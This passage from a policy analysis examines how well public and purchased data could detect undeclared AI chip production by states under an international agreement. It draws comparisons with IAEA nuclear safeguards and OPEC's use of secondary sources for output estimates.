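On October 9, 2025, China's commerce ministry added 14 foreign organizations to its Unreliable Entity List. One was TechInsights, the firm behind the Huawei teardowns. The list also names nine of its subsidiaries, including those in Japan, South Korea and the United States. *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), from the Japanese trade-control center CISTEC, translates the full announcement. The announcement bars the listed organizations from trade involving China and from new investment there. It also forbids people and organizations in China to do business or cooperate with them, and in particular to send them data or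 sensitive information. Earlier listings had mostly used only the trade and investment bans, and CISTEC thinks the ministry added the ban on cooperation with TechInsights in mind.

The October listing probably still applies. Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) reports that China lifted the measures it had announced in March 2025 and suspended for a year those it had announced in April. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, but the commerce ministry's statement covers only the 11 American organizations listed in April. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, gives no end date for the October listing.

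TechInsights has continued to analyze Chinese chips since the listing. It identified the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9030 two months later, and its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) was still covering Chinese chipmakers in June 2026. But the Kirin 9030 came from a phone on general sale, while a Chinese dealer or data center employee who supplied the firm with an Ascend accelerator would now be breaking the ban. TechInsights can still buy chips outside China, but it is harder to tell how those samples left the country and whether they are typical of current production.

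### SMIC's missing process figures

SMIC stopped reporting revenue by process in the spring of 2022. Its 2021 annual report still divided revenue among seven groups of processes, the most advanced of which combined 28 nm with FinFET, the type of transistor that SMIC uses at 14 nm and below. The first-quarter results that SMIC (2022) published on May 12 divided wafer revenue only by application and wafer size, and gave no reason for the change. The company description in that announcement still said that SMIC's processes ranged from 0.35 micron to 14 nanometers. By its third-quarter results in November, SMIC (2022) had replaced "14 nanometer" with "FinFET", which also covers 7 nm.

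SMIC's remaining figures set only a loose limit on its advanced output. Wafers brought in 92.5 percent of its $1.84 billion in first-quarter revenue, and 12-inch wafers, the size used for advanced chips, made up 66.5 percent of wafer revenue, or $1.13 billion. At an assumed $10,000 per advanced wafer, SMIC could have shipped at most 113,000 of them. At the yields CSIS reports for the Ascend 910C, about six finished accelerators per wafer, that is enough for 680,000 accelerators in one quarter, close to what most analysts think Huawei made in all of 2025. If SMIC had still reported revenue for its old FinFET and 28 nm group, and that group's share had been 15 percent, the limit would have fallen to about 153,000 accelerators.

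An analyst could look for a rise in the average wafer price instead. SMIC still publishes its total shipments, converted into 8-inch wafers. If it replaced ordinary production with 10,000 advanced 12-inch wafers, equal in area to 22,500 8-inch wafers, its average revenue per wafer would rise by less than 5 percent. The actual average rose by 13 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, from $821 to $926. SMIC attributed its revenue growth to product mix, prices and higher shipments without saying how much each contributed, so an analyst could not pick out a change of 5 percent.

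SMIC was probably already making 7 nm chips when it stopped publishing the figure, so it had a reason to hide its production from American regulators. It also had a commercial reason, because competitors and customers could use the figure. The timing doesn't show why it stopped.

### Taiwan, South Korea and the West

Democratic governments protect chip technology too. In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to set prison terms of five to twelve years for stealing or leaking trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign power. The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below and some advanced packaging. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people, one of whom had gone to work for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, over TSMC's 2 nm secrets. The law doesn't make a wafer count secret, but a yield could well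 be a trade secret, and employees of equipment makers now have more reason to be careful about what they tell analysts.

South Korea's law on industrial technology goes further in one respect by restricting what public bodies may release. In 2018, when sick workers and bereaved families were seeking workplace safety reports on Samsung's chip plants, the industry ministry decided that the reports contained national core technology. A 2019 amendment then barred public bodies from releasing information on such technologies unless disclosure would do no harm to national security or the economy. The safety reports describe production steps and the chemicals used in them, which could help an outsider judge what a plant makes.

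In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes information in export license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore can't look up how many accelerators Nvidia has permission to sell to China.

Ordinary business confidentiality probably hides more than any of these laws do. When the US Commerce Department asked chip companies about their inventories and customers in 2021, TSMC replied but withheld customer-specific data. Other companies have chosen to report less. ASML decided to stop publishing quarterly orders from 2026, and Nvidia's revenue table no longer separates computing from networking.

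| Missing or restricted data | Reason | Method it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese corporate registries | Legal restriction | Search for hidden plants and shell companies | Stock exchange filings, foreign suppliers' records, satellite images |
| Interviews with Chinese suppliers | Legal risk | Capacity estimates | Imports of lithography machines, foreign toolmakers' sales |
| Chips and data from TechInsights' contacts in China | Legal ban | Teardowns | Samples bought abroad, other laboratories |
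| SMIC's revenue by process | Company's choice | Conversion of revenue into wafers | Revenue by wafer size, teardowns |
| Taiwanese yields | Trade secrets, with criminal penalties | Conversion of wafers into chips | Analysts' ranges |
| Korean plant reports | Legal ban | Estimates of memory output | Export data, company accounts |
| US export licenses | Legal confidentiality | Tracking of chips sent abroad | Importing countries' customs data |
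| TSMC's output by customer | Commercial confidentiality | Division of wafers among designers | Designers' own revenue |
| ASML's quarterly orders | Company's choice | Forecasts of capacity | Quarterly sales by region |
| Nvidia's computing revenue | Company's choice | Conversion of revenue into chips | Managers' remarks, earlier ratios |

The substitutes for withheld information are weakest for China. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands withhold technical details, but their companies still publish accounts and sell to foreign customers who keep their own records.

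### Where disclosure has grown

Some companies have become more open about AI chips. Nvidia gave totals for Hopper and Blackwell, and Amazon gave a count for Trainium2. Meta then disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, according to Epoch AI. Meta's figure doesn't separate the chip generations, but it gives a rough minimum for a program that Epoch AI's dataset leaves out.

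Companies tend to volunteer such numbers when they are impressive. Intel said in late 2024 that it aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025. Epoch AI finds no separately reported Gaudi revenue since then, only $361 million in related inventory write-offs, and doubts that Intel reached its target. A verifier can't rely on any of these companies to publish the same number next year, and Amazon has already switched to reporting a combined figure for all its AI chips.

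Cambricon's unit figures are a better model, because Chinese rules call for listed manufacturers to report how much they produce, sell and hold in stock. A reader can compare one year with the next whether or not the company is doing well. But the rules let companies leave out state secrets and some trade secrets, so the government could end this disclosure without changing the law. Huawei isn't listed, so it doesn't have to report these figures.

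### The incentive to close or distort data

Once public data help to expose a state's false declarations, the state has a reason to restrict them. Something like this seems to have happened in China in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American think tank studies based on open sources had alarmed officials in Beijing and contributed to limits on foreign access to such sources. The think tanks named included CSET, a Georgetown University research center. CSET had used CNKI, a Chinese database of academic papers, and learned in March 2023 that its access to the database would change. Schneider and Zhang (2023) list studies of how the Chinese military acquires semiconductors among those that helped speed up the restrictions. Those studies were similar to the work a verifier of chip production would do.

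But the studies can't be the whole explanation. Wind announced its first restrictions in 2022, after the new data rules, and Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* describes the limits on CNKI as part of a wider effort to control data leaving the country. The evidence on TechInsights is also mixed. MLex notes that the listing followed the firm's report on the Ascend 910C, and one of the ministry's stated reasons, helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, fits TechInsights well. Yet the firm's discoveries in 2023 and 2024 had not led to a listing. The ministry acted in October 2025, on the same day it tightened export controls on rare earths during a trade dispute with the United States.

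A withdrawal is weak evidence of cheating because honest states also withdraw data. Suppose that one chipmaking state in ten cheats, and that in a given year a cheating state has a 40 percent chance of withdrawing an important statistic and an honest state has a 10 percent chance. A state that withdraws one then has a 31 percent chance of being a cheat. If honest states come to resent the scrutiny and their chance of withdrawing a statistic rises to 30 percent, the chance that a withdrawing state is cheating falls to 13 percent, barely above the initial 10 percent.

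Distorted data are worse than missing data because outsiders notice when a table disappears but may not notice when a company moves a product into another category. SMIC's switch from "14 nanometer" to "FinFET", for example, kept the description accurate but made it less informative.

*Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), from CNAS, another think tank whose work reportedly provoked Beijing, argues that the restrictions make both countries less safe because rivals who distrust each other need more information. An honest state that closes its data also loses an easy way to support its own declaration. This loss falls mainly on honest states, so it won't deter a state that plans to cheat from closing its data.

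### A duty to keep data open

An agreement could oblige its parties to keep certain statistics and filings public, and let the technical body question any party that withdrew one. Arms control offers a precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other remote means. SALT II, which never entered into force, also banned the encryption of missile test data whenever it impeded verification. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of violating that rule, and the two sides disagreed about which data were necessary for verification. The more specific START treaty of 1991 banned nearly all encryption of test data and required both sides to exchange recordings of their tests.

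A rule for chip data should be equally specific. It should require "monthly exports by six-digit code and partner country, within 45 days" rather than "relevant trade statistics", which would invite the same argument. It could also require foundries' revenue by process and designers' unit counts. It should say how to classify new processes, since otherwise a foundry could comply while reporting 7 nm and 28 nm together, as SMIC once did. It should also protect the right to buy and dissect chips, which would require China to exempt treaty-related teardowns from its measures against TechInsights.

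The duty would make a withdrawal more informative by giving honest states a reason to avoid it. In the example above, if honest states withdrew data only 2 percent of the time and cheating states 40 percent of the time, there would be a 69 percent chance that a state withdrawing data was cheating. Cheating states would probably adapt by withdrawing data less often. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 36 percent, but in the other 90 percent of cases they would have to leave their data open or falsify them.

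Even 69 percent would justify questions and perhaps an inspection, but not a finding of guilt. Companies reorganize their accounts for ordinary reasons, and the US government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed American trade statistics for weeks. A party that wants to change a listed series could publish the old and new versions side by side for a year so that verifiers can connect them. Verifiers should also keep their own copies from the start, in case a government removes or revises old figures.

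Enforcement would probably be slow, and a state could make a great many undeclared chips in the meantime. The International Monetary Fund, whose members must supply economic statistics, censured Argentina in 2013 over inaccurate inflation and growth figures and didn't lift the censure until 2016.

A cheating state could also use a public list to see which figures to falsify. The technical body could reduce this risk by listing more series than it needs and not revealing which ones it relies on most. Records in other countries are safer still, because China can close its own registries but can't stop the Netherlands from publishing machine exports or South Korea from publishing memory exports. The duty is most valuable when it binds the suppliers' governments as well as the state whose declaration is in doubt. It would help least in checking the production of chips that a company like Huawei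 makes from domestic parts.

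## How much undeclared production public data alone could detect

Even if every state kept its statistics and company filings open, production estimates based on them would have a margin of error, and a state could hide production within it. A standard statistical test shows how much a state could hide.

### The detection threshold

The verifier compares a state's declared output, D, with an outsider's independent estimate, E, and raises an alarm if E − D exceeds a chosen limit. The verifier will often accuse honest states if the limit is low and will miss cheats if it is high.

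Assume that the estimate is right on average and that its errors follow a bell curve. The typical size of an error is the standard error. For an honest state, E − D is nothing but error, and it exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5 percent of the time. A limit at that point therefore keeps false alarms to 5 percent. If the state hides some of its output, the average of E − D rises by the hidden amount. To give a 90 percent chance of an alarm, the hidden amount must be 1.282 standard errors above the limit. This gives the detection threshold, the smallest undeclared quantity that the test would reveal with the stated probabilities:

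threshold = (z for false alarms + z for missed detections) × standard error

Each z is a number of standard errors, here 1.645 and 1.282, so the threshold is about 2.93 standard errors.

Suppose a state makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year, somewhat less than Nvidia's annual rate at the end of 2025. With a standard error of 10 percent, or one million, the alarm limit is 1.6 million and the threshold is 2.9 million. If the state hid 2.9 million and declared the other 7.1 million, it would have a one-in-ten chance of escaping detection, and if it hid only 1.6 million, it would have an even chance.

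| Actual output | Standard error | Alarm limit | Detection threshold | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 1.64 million | 2.93 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 3% | 494,000 | 878,000 | 9% |
| 250,000 | 30% | 123,000 | 219,000 | 88% |

Epoch AI's interval for quarterly sales of Nvidia's B300 implies an error of roughly 10 percent, and its interval for Google's TPU v6e implies 15 percent. An error of 3 percent would be far better than either. The few comparisons with disclosed figures suggest that such intervals are too narrow.

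The producer in the last row resembles Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If that range is a 90 percent interval, the standard error is close to 30 percent. Such a producer could leave most of its output undeclared, but the hidden amount would be only about a thirteenth of what the large producer could hide if its output were estimated with a 10 percent error.

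A bell curve fits errors this wide poorly because it allows for negative production. Using the ratio of E to D works better. With a 30 percent error, the threshold is then an actual output 2.4 times the declared one. With Epoch AI's typical interval, a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, the threshold is about twice the declared output.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar test for decades. A plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid can't count it piece by piece, so it keeps a balance:

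material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors compare the result with its standard error, called sigma-MUF. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* shows how much easier a given missing amount is to detect when that standard error is smaller.

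The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also had to decide how much missing material matters. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group proposed values in 1977 for four goals: the quantity to detect, the time allowed, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

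Large plants have trouble meeting that goal because the measurement error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the smallest loss it could detect 90 percent of the time is 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities.

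The IAEA accepted the 1977 values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes the opposing view of a researcher named Miller, who thought it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria, partly to keep the safeguards system credible. The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If they set a significant quantity of chips too small for public data to detect, they would have to either accept the gap openly or fund stronger checks.

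For chips, the closest equivalent is the residual in memory or packaging. Journalists have also produced a balance for finished chips. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 GPUs, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

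Nuclear inspectors have two advantages over an outsider who estimates chip production. They can test their instruments repeatedly to learn how large the errors are, whereas chip estimates can be checked against only a handful of company disclosures. They also remeasure a sample of the operator's material, while an outsider with only public data can't remeasure anything inside the factory. The *MUF-D* statistic then corrects the material balance for the differences between the inspectors' measurements and the operator's. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* splits its variance into three components and links different kinds of falsification to one or more of them, which helps inspectors decide where to focus their effort.

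### Why more sources help less than expected

Averaging several estimates reduces the error, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose n estimates each have a standard error s, and the errors of any two have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, is:

variance = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

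The formula comes from adding up the errors. Each estimate contributes its variance, s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of estimates contributes r × s². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average.

The average of five estimates with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.68s². Its standard error is 0.82s, only 18 percent lower than that of a single estimate, compared with 55 percent lower if the five were independent. The table gives the detection threshold for the producer of 10 million H100-equivalents when each estimate has a 10 percent error.

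| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 million | 2.93 million | 2.93 million |
| 2 | 2.07 million | 2.36 million | 2.62 million |
| 5 | 1.31 million | 1.94 million | 2.41 million |
| 20 | 0.65 million | 1.69 million | 2.30 million |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.60 million | 2.27 million |

A correlation of 0.6 would mean that 60 percent of the variance comes from something the estimates share, such as an assumed wafer price or Nvidia's reported revenue. Nobody has measured the correlation for chip estimates, but it is unlikely to be near zero because so many of them share sources.

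Two independent estimates give a lower detection threshold than any number of estimates with a correlation of 0.6. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore look for a source with different origins, such as memory makers' delivery records, before paying a fifth analyst to model Nvidia's revenue.

### Several years of declarations

A verifier can also add up several years of data. The same formula applies, with n as the number of years and r as the share of the variance that persists from one year to the next. If the state makes 10 million H100-equivalents every year and the errors are unrelated from year to year, five years of data lower the threshold from 2.9 million a year to 1.3 million. If r = 0.6, the threshold falls only to 2.4 million.

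The total a state could hide still grows. Over those five years, the threshold for the combined amount is 6.5 million with unrelated errors and 12 million at r = 0.6. A state that hid 500,000 a year for ten years would have a 47 percent chance of setting off an alarm with unrelated errors and a 15 percent chance at r = 0.6.

Rapid growth makes older data less useful. If output rises 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for about 60 percent of the five-year total. If a state hides the same share each year and the errors are unrelated from year to year, combining five years of data lowers the detection threshold from 29 percent of output to 19 percent. With constant output, the threshold would fall to 13 percent.

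The calculations so far assume that estimates are right on average, but a persistent bias in either direction would change the results. If estimates were always 15 percent too low, as Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was, the threshold for the large producer would rise from 2.9 million to 4.4 million. If they were always 10 percent too high, an honest state's chance of a false alarm would rise from 5 percent to 26 percent.

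The verifier could try to remove the bias by comparing its estimates with the state's first few declarations. If E was consistently 10 percent above D and the gap then jumped to 40 percent, the change would be suspicious even if nobody knew the right prices. This works only if the early declarations were honest. If the state had hidden the same share of its output from the start, the verifier would mistake the hidden chips for an error in its estimate.

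The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of states tested. If the verifier tests ten honest states once a year at the 5 percent level, and their errors are independent, it will wrongly accuse at least one of them in 40 percent of years. Testing at the 0.5 percent level would reduce that to about 5 percent of years, but it would raise the threshold for the large producer to 3.9 million.

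### The unassigned packaging lines

Packaging data suggest a similar margin. Epoch AI left 13 percent of TSMC's 2025 CoWoS capacity unassigned. At 15.3 good packages per wafer, that is enough capacity for about 1.3 million chips the size of a B300, or 3.2 million H100-equivalents.

Most of this capacity probably didn't produce hidden accelerators, and the timing suggests that production lines were idle. After jumping in the spring, the unassigned share stayed at 14 to 16 percent for the rest of the year, while TSMC was adding capacity rapidly. Epoch AI also assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between year-end figures. If TSMC installed many of the machines late in the year, part of the unassigned capacity never existed. Overestimating total capacity by 5 percent would by itself add enough apparent unassigned capacity for about 490,000 B300s.

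The leftover HBM was enough for only about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the unassigned packaging lines could have handled. To fill those lines, a hidden producer would have needed more memory, either from a stockpile or from a source missing from the estimates.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can move without appearing in official records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

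Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about 90 percent of the diversions on Epoch AI's list. To estimate the rest, its researchers had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. They use a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text, though a note gives 10 to 60. They base their central figure of about 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China, the total smuggled there would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

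A second estimate starts from sellers inside China and multiplies their number by their typical sales. The two methods give these results:

| Method | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the other two. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two errors were independent, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that both probably include some of the same chips.

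Other smuggling estimates also build on one another. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It also searched Chinese marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called those data patchy. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later started from the CNAS figure to reach a cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took parts of its seller model from CNAS. The three results are fairly close, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

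ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes from the wide range in its figures that the US government needs a way to see what cloud companies are doing, because it can't otherwise know how China uses computing power.

Smuggled chips differ from undeclared production because Nvidia sold them and reported the revenue, and its suppliers recorded the parts. A factory's declaration could be completely accurate even if hundreds of thousands of its chips later went missing. The smuggling figures therefore measure a second gap, which would add to any production the factories failed to declare.

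### What the proposals would need to detect

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

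According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed to the plan, the two governments would trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train dangerous AI. By the plan's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carried out the plan's policies competently. The 1.5 percent in the summary is slightly above this range. The comments also give a median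 of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any later detection.

The table shows the chance of an alarm if a state that makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year hid various amounts in one year. An honest state would have a 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm. The first row uses the 10,000 H100s from the MIRI draft's training example.

| Amount hidden | H100-equivalents | Chance of an alarm, 10% error | Chance of an alarm, 3% error |
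|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's training example | 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Median estimate of smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 | 16% | 71% |
| Plan A's median for a covert project | 1.5 million | 44% | Over 99% |
| Unassigned CoWoS capacity in 2025 | 3.2 million | 94% | Over 99% |

The test is useless at the scale of the MIRI example. The Plan A row makes the test look better than it should, because the plan's figure is for a later year, when the industry would be much larger. If output were 100 million H100-equivalents a year, a 10 percent error would be 10 million, and hiding 1.5 million would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 7 percent.

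A comparison in percentages avoids this problem. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. At that rate of growth, a threshold of 29 percent of annual world output equals almost 20 percent of the stock, 13 times the 1.5 percent that Plan A assumes China could hide. With a standard error of 3 percent, the threshold is still about 6 percent of the stock. To detect 1.5 percent, outsiders would have to estimate a year's production with a standard error of less than 0.8 percent.

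Under Plan A, governments use chipmakers' customer records to find existing chips and put auditors in the factories to follow new ones, so the plan does not depend on public data to detect undeclared production. Its estimate of hidden computing power concerns chips diverted around the start of the deal. Those chips matter less as the legal stock grows, but a hidden factory would keep adding to the hidden stock. If the auditors were kept out and only public data remained, the plan's 1.5 percent estimate would no longer be a safe assumption.

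The number of hidden chips would affect a covert project's timetable. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply on behalf of the plan's team says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading AI companies had before the deal, and around a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. With ten times as many hidden chips, the project would have about a third of the companies' former computing power, and the 10 percent estimate would no longer apply.

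The problem gets harder over time. As the industry grows, the detection threshold rises in absolute terms, just as it does for a larger plutonium plant. According to a forecast in Astral Codex Ten, better chips and algorithms will also reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous AI, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has a physical minimum.

### If an alarm only leads to an inspection

Supporters of public data can reply that an alarm only has to trigger an inspection, not prove anything, so the agreement can tolerate more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the alarm limit for the large producer falls from 1.6 million to 840,000, and the threshold falls from 2.9 million to 2.1 million. A state hiding 500,000 would set off an alarm 37 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

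If verifiers inspected one state in five at random, a cheating state would have a 20 percent chance of a visit. Using public data to choose which states to inspect would nearly double that chance without adding visits to honest states. Even a modest risk of detection may deter a government that expects serious penalties. One discovery can also expose years of earlier violations, which is why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trade.

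But an alarm would be weak evidence of cheating. If one state in ten were hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and the rest were honest, only 17 percent of alarms would involve a cheating state. The agreement would have to treat inspections as routine, because governments that saw each one as an accusation might leave. The reply on behalf of Plan A's team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly by 2040 at about 50 percent, far higher than its estimate of the chance that a covert project succeeds.

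Inspectors also need to know where to go. A gap of two million H100-equivalents in a national total doesn't identify a building, and inspectors may find nothing at the declared factories if the chips came from elsewhere. More specific evidence can be much more useful, even when it involves very few chips. For example, a teardown led investigators to the source of Huawei's TSMC-made dies.

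## How an international body would buy and use commercial data

A state could hide a large share of its chip output if an agreement's technical body relied only on public data, but the body could also buy unpublished data. It would need rules for choosing suppliers and for responding when a purchased estimate contradicts a declaration. Nuclear inspectors, oil exporters and atmospheric scientists have all checked states' reports against outside data, with very different results.

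### From discrepancy to finding at the IAEA

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. For two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, most seriously in Iraq. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's governing Board asked it to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013).

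The IAEA's legal basis for checking that states' declarations are complete is one paragraph of the standard safeguards agreement, which the agency reads as both authorizing and requiring such checks. Iran and some lawyers have disputed this reading. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) points out that the agency had just added to the footnote defending it. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by explicitly including the duty to check completeness and the right to use purchased data.

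The IAEA compares declarations with news reports, scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says that states that accept an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement, also provide information on their trade in specialized nuclear equipment. Private groups sometimes contribute. At a press conference in August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear construction, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that some of the group's information later proved accurate. These sources mostly help inspectors decide where to look. The IAEA (2014) told its members that accounting for nuclear material and checking it in the field would remain at the core of its work.

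The Additional Protocol also sets out what happens when outside information conflicts with a declaration. The IAEA normally asks the state to explain first, and it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can request access to the location, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting that site. They can request access before asking for an explanation if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

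The protocol limits these powers by forbidding the agency to check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically" (quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a course from PNNL, a US national laboratory). In the course, one of the protocol's designers explains that they wanted inspectors to be able to resolve questions at a technical level, without turning each one into a political dispute. If a question stays open, the director general reports it to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

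In Iran's case this took almost seven years. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and accused the IAEA of ignoring documents that Israel had supplied. The agency's director general replied that it takes no information at face value, as Russia in Global Affairs recounts. Inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other undeclared places in 2019 and 2020. The head of the IAEA told the Board in 2025 that they had found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which the IAEA provided in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025.

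The process can be much faster. In February 1993 the IAEA, relying partly on American satellite images, demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on April 1. A refusal is easier to judge than a doubtful explanation, so an AI agreement should treat refusing access as a violation in itself. The process would also need to be quick, because sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

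But a finding doesn't get inspectors into a building. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day that Israeli and American strikes began, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They still had not seen the plant in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. The agency can buy satellite images of the whole area, but they have not shown either.

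### OPEC's secondary sources

OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and its partners in the OPEC+ group set output quotas for their members. A member that exceeds its quota has a reason to underreport its output, so OPEC also collects estimates from outside organizations, which it calls secondary sources. It averages these estimates to get an independent measure of each member's output, as MEES, an oil industry newsletter, explains. An AI body that bought analysts' estimates of chip output would do much the same.

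OPEC's members also choose who assesses their output. On March 31, 2022, ministers replaced the International Energy Agency (IEA), which mainly represents oil-importing countries, with the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. One person told Argus, a price-reporting company, that the IEA had compromised its technical analysis to fit a narrative. Argus also reported a complaint about large revisions to the IEA's demand figures. But the IEA had also criticized OPEC+ for doing too little about high energy prices. Argus was one of the sources the ministers kept, so it was reporting on a competitor's removal. The IEA responded by making its monthly OPEC+ output figures free.

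In February 2025 ministers dropped Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration as sources and added Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The official statement, reproduced by Euro-Petrole, cites an analysis by OPEC's secretariat but doesn't say what was wrong with the old sources. In 2022 Rystad's chief executive said the company was "very proud" to be chosen, according to Energy Voice. OilX's owner, Energy Aspects (2025), called its own selection prestigious. Firms that value the appointment this highly have a reason to avoid annoying the members, whether or not any firm has changed an estimate.

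Argus' *Opec+ JMMC sees no need to expedite return of output* (2025) lists eight sources that OPEC now averages. Two of them, Platts and IHS Markit, belong to S&P Global, so the company supplies a quarter of the average if OPEC weights all sources equally.

Changing the list of sources can also change the average estimate. Suppose five sources estimate a state's output at 10 million chips and two at 11 million, for an average of 10.29 million. If the state's allies replaced the two high sources with three that estimated 10 million, the average would fall by almost 3 percent without any change in production.

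Members and outsiders may also measure different things. For June 2025, Saudi Arabia reported production of 9.75 million barrels a day but a "supply to market" of 9.36 million, which excludes movements in and out of storage. Platts estimated 9.54 million, according to S&P Global (2025). The choice of measure mattered far more in August 2026. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)*, reports that the secondary sources' figures for OPEC+ members with quotas rose by 627,000 barrels a day that month, while Saudi production fell by 1.9 million, according to a footnote in OPEC's report. A chip agreement that counted deliveries could miss a stockpile in the same way.

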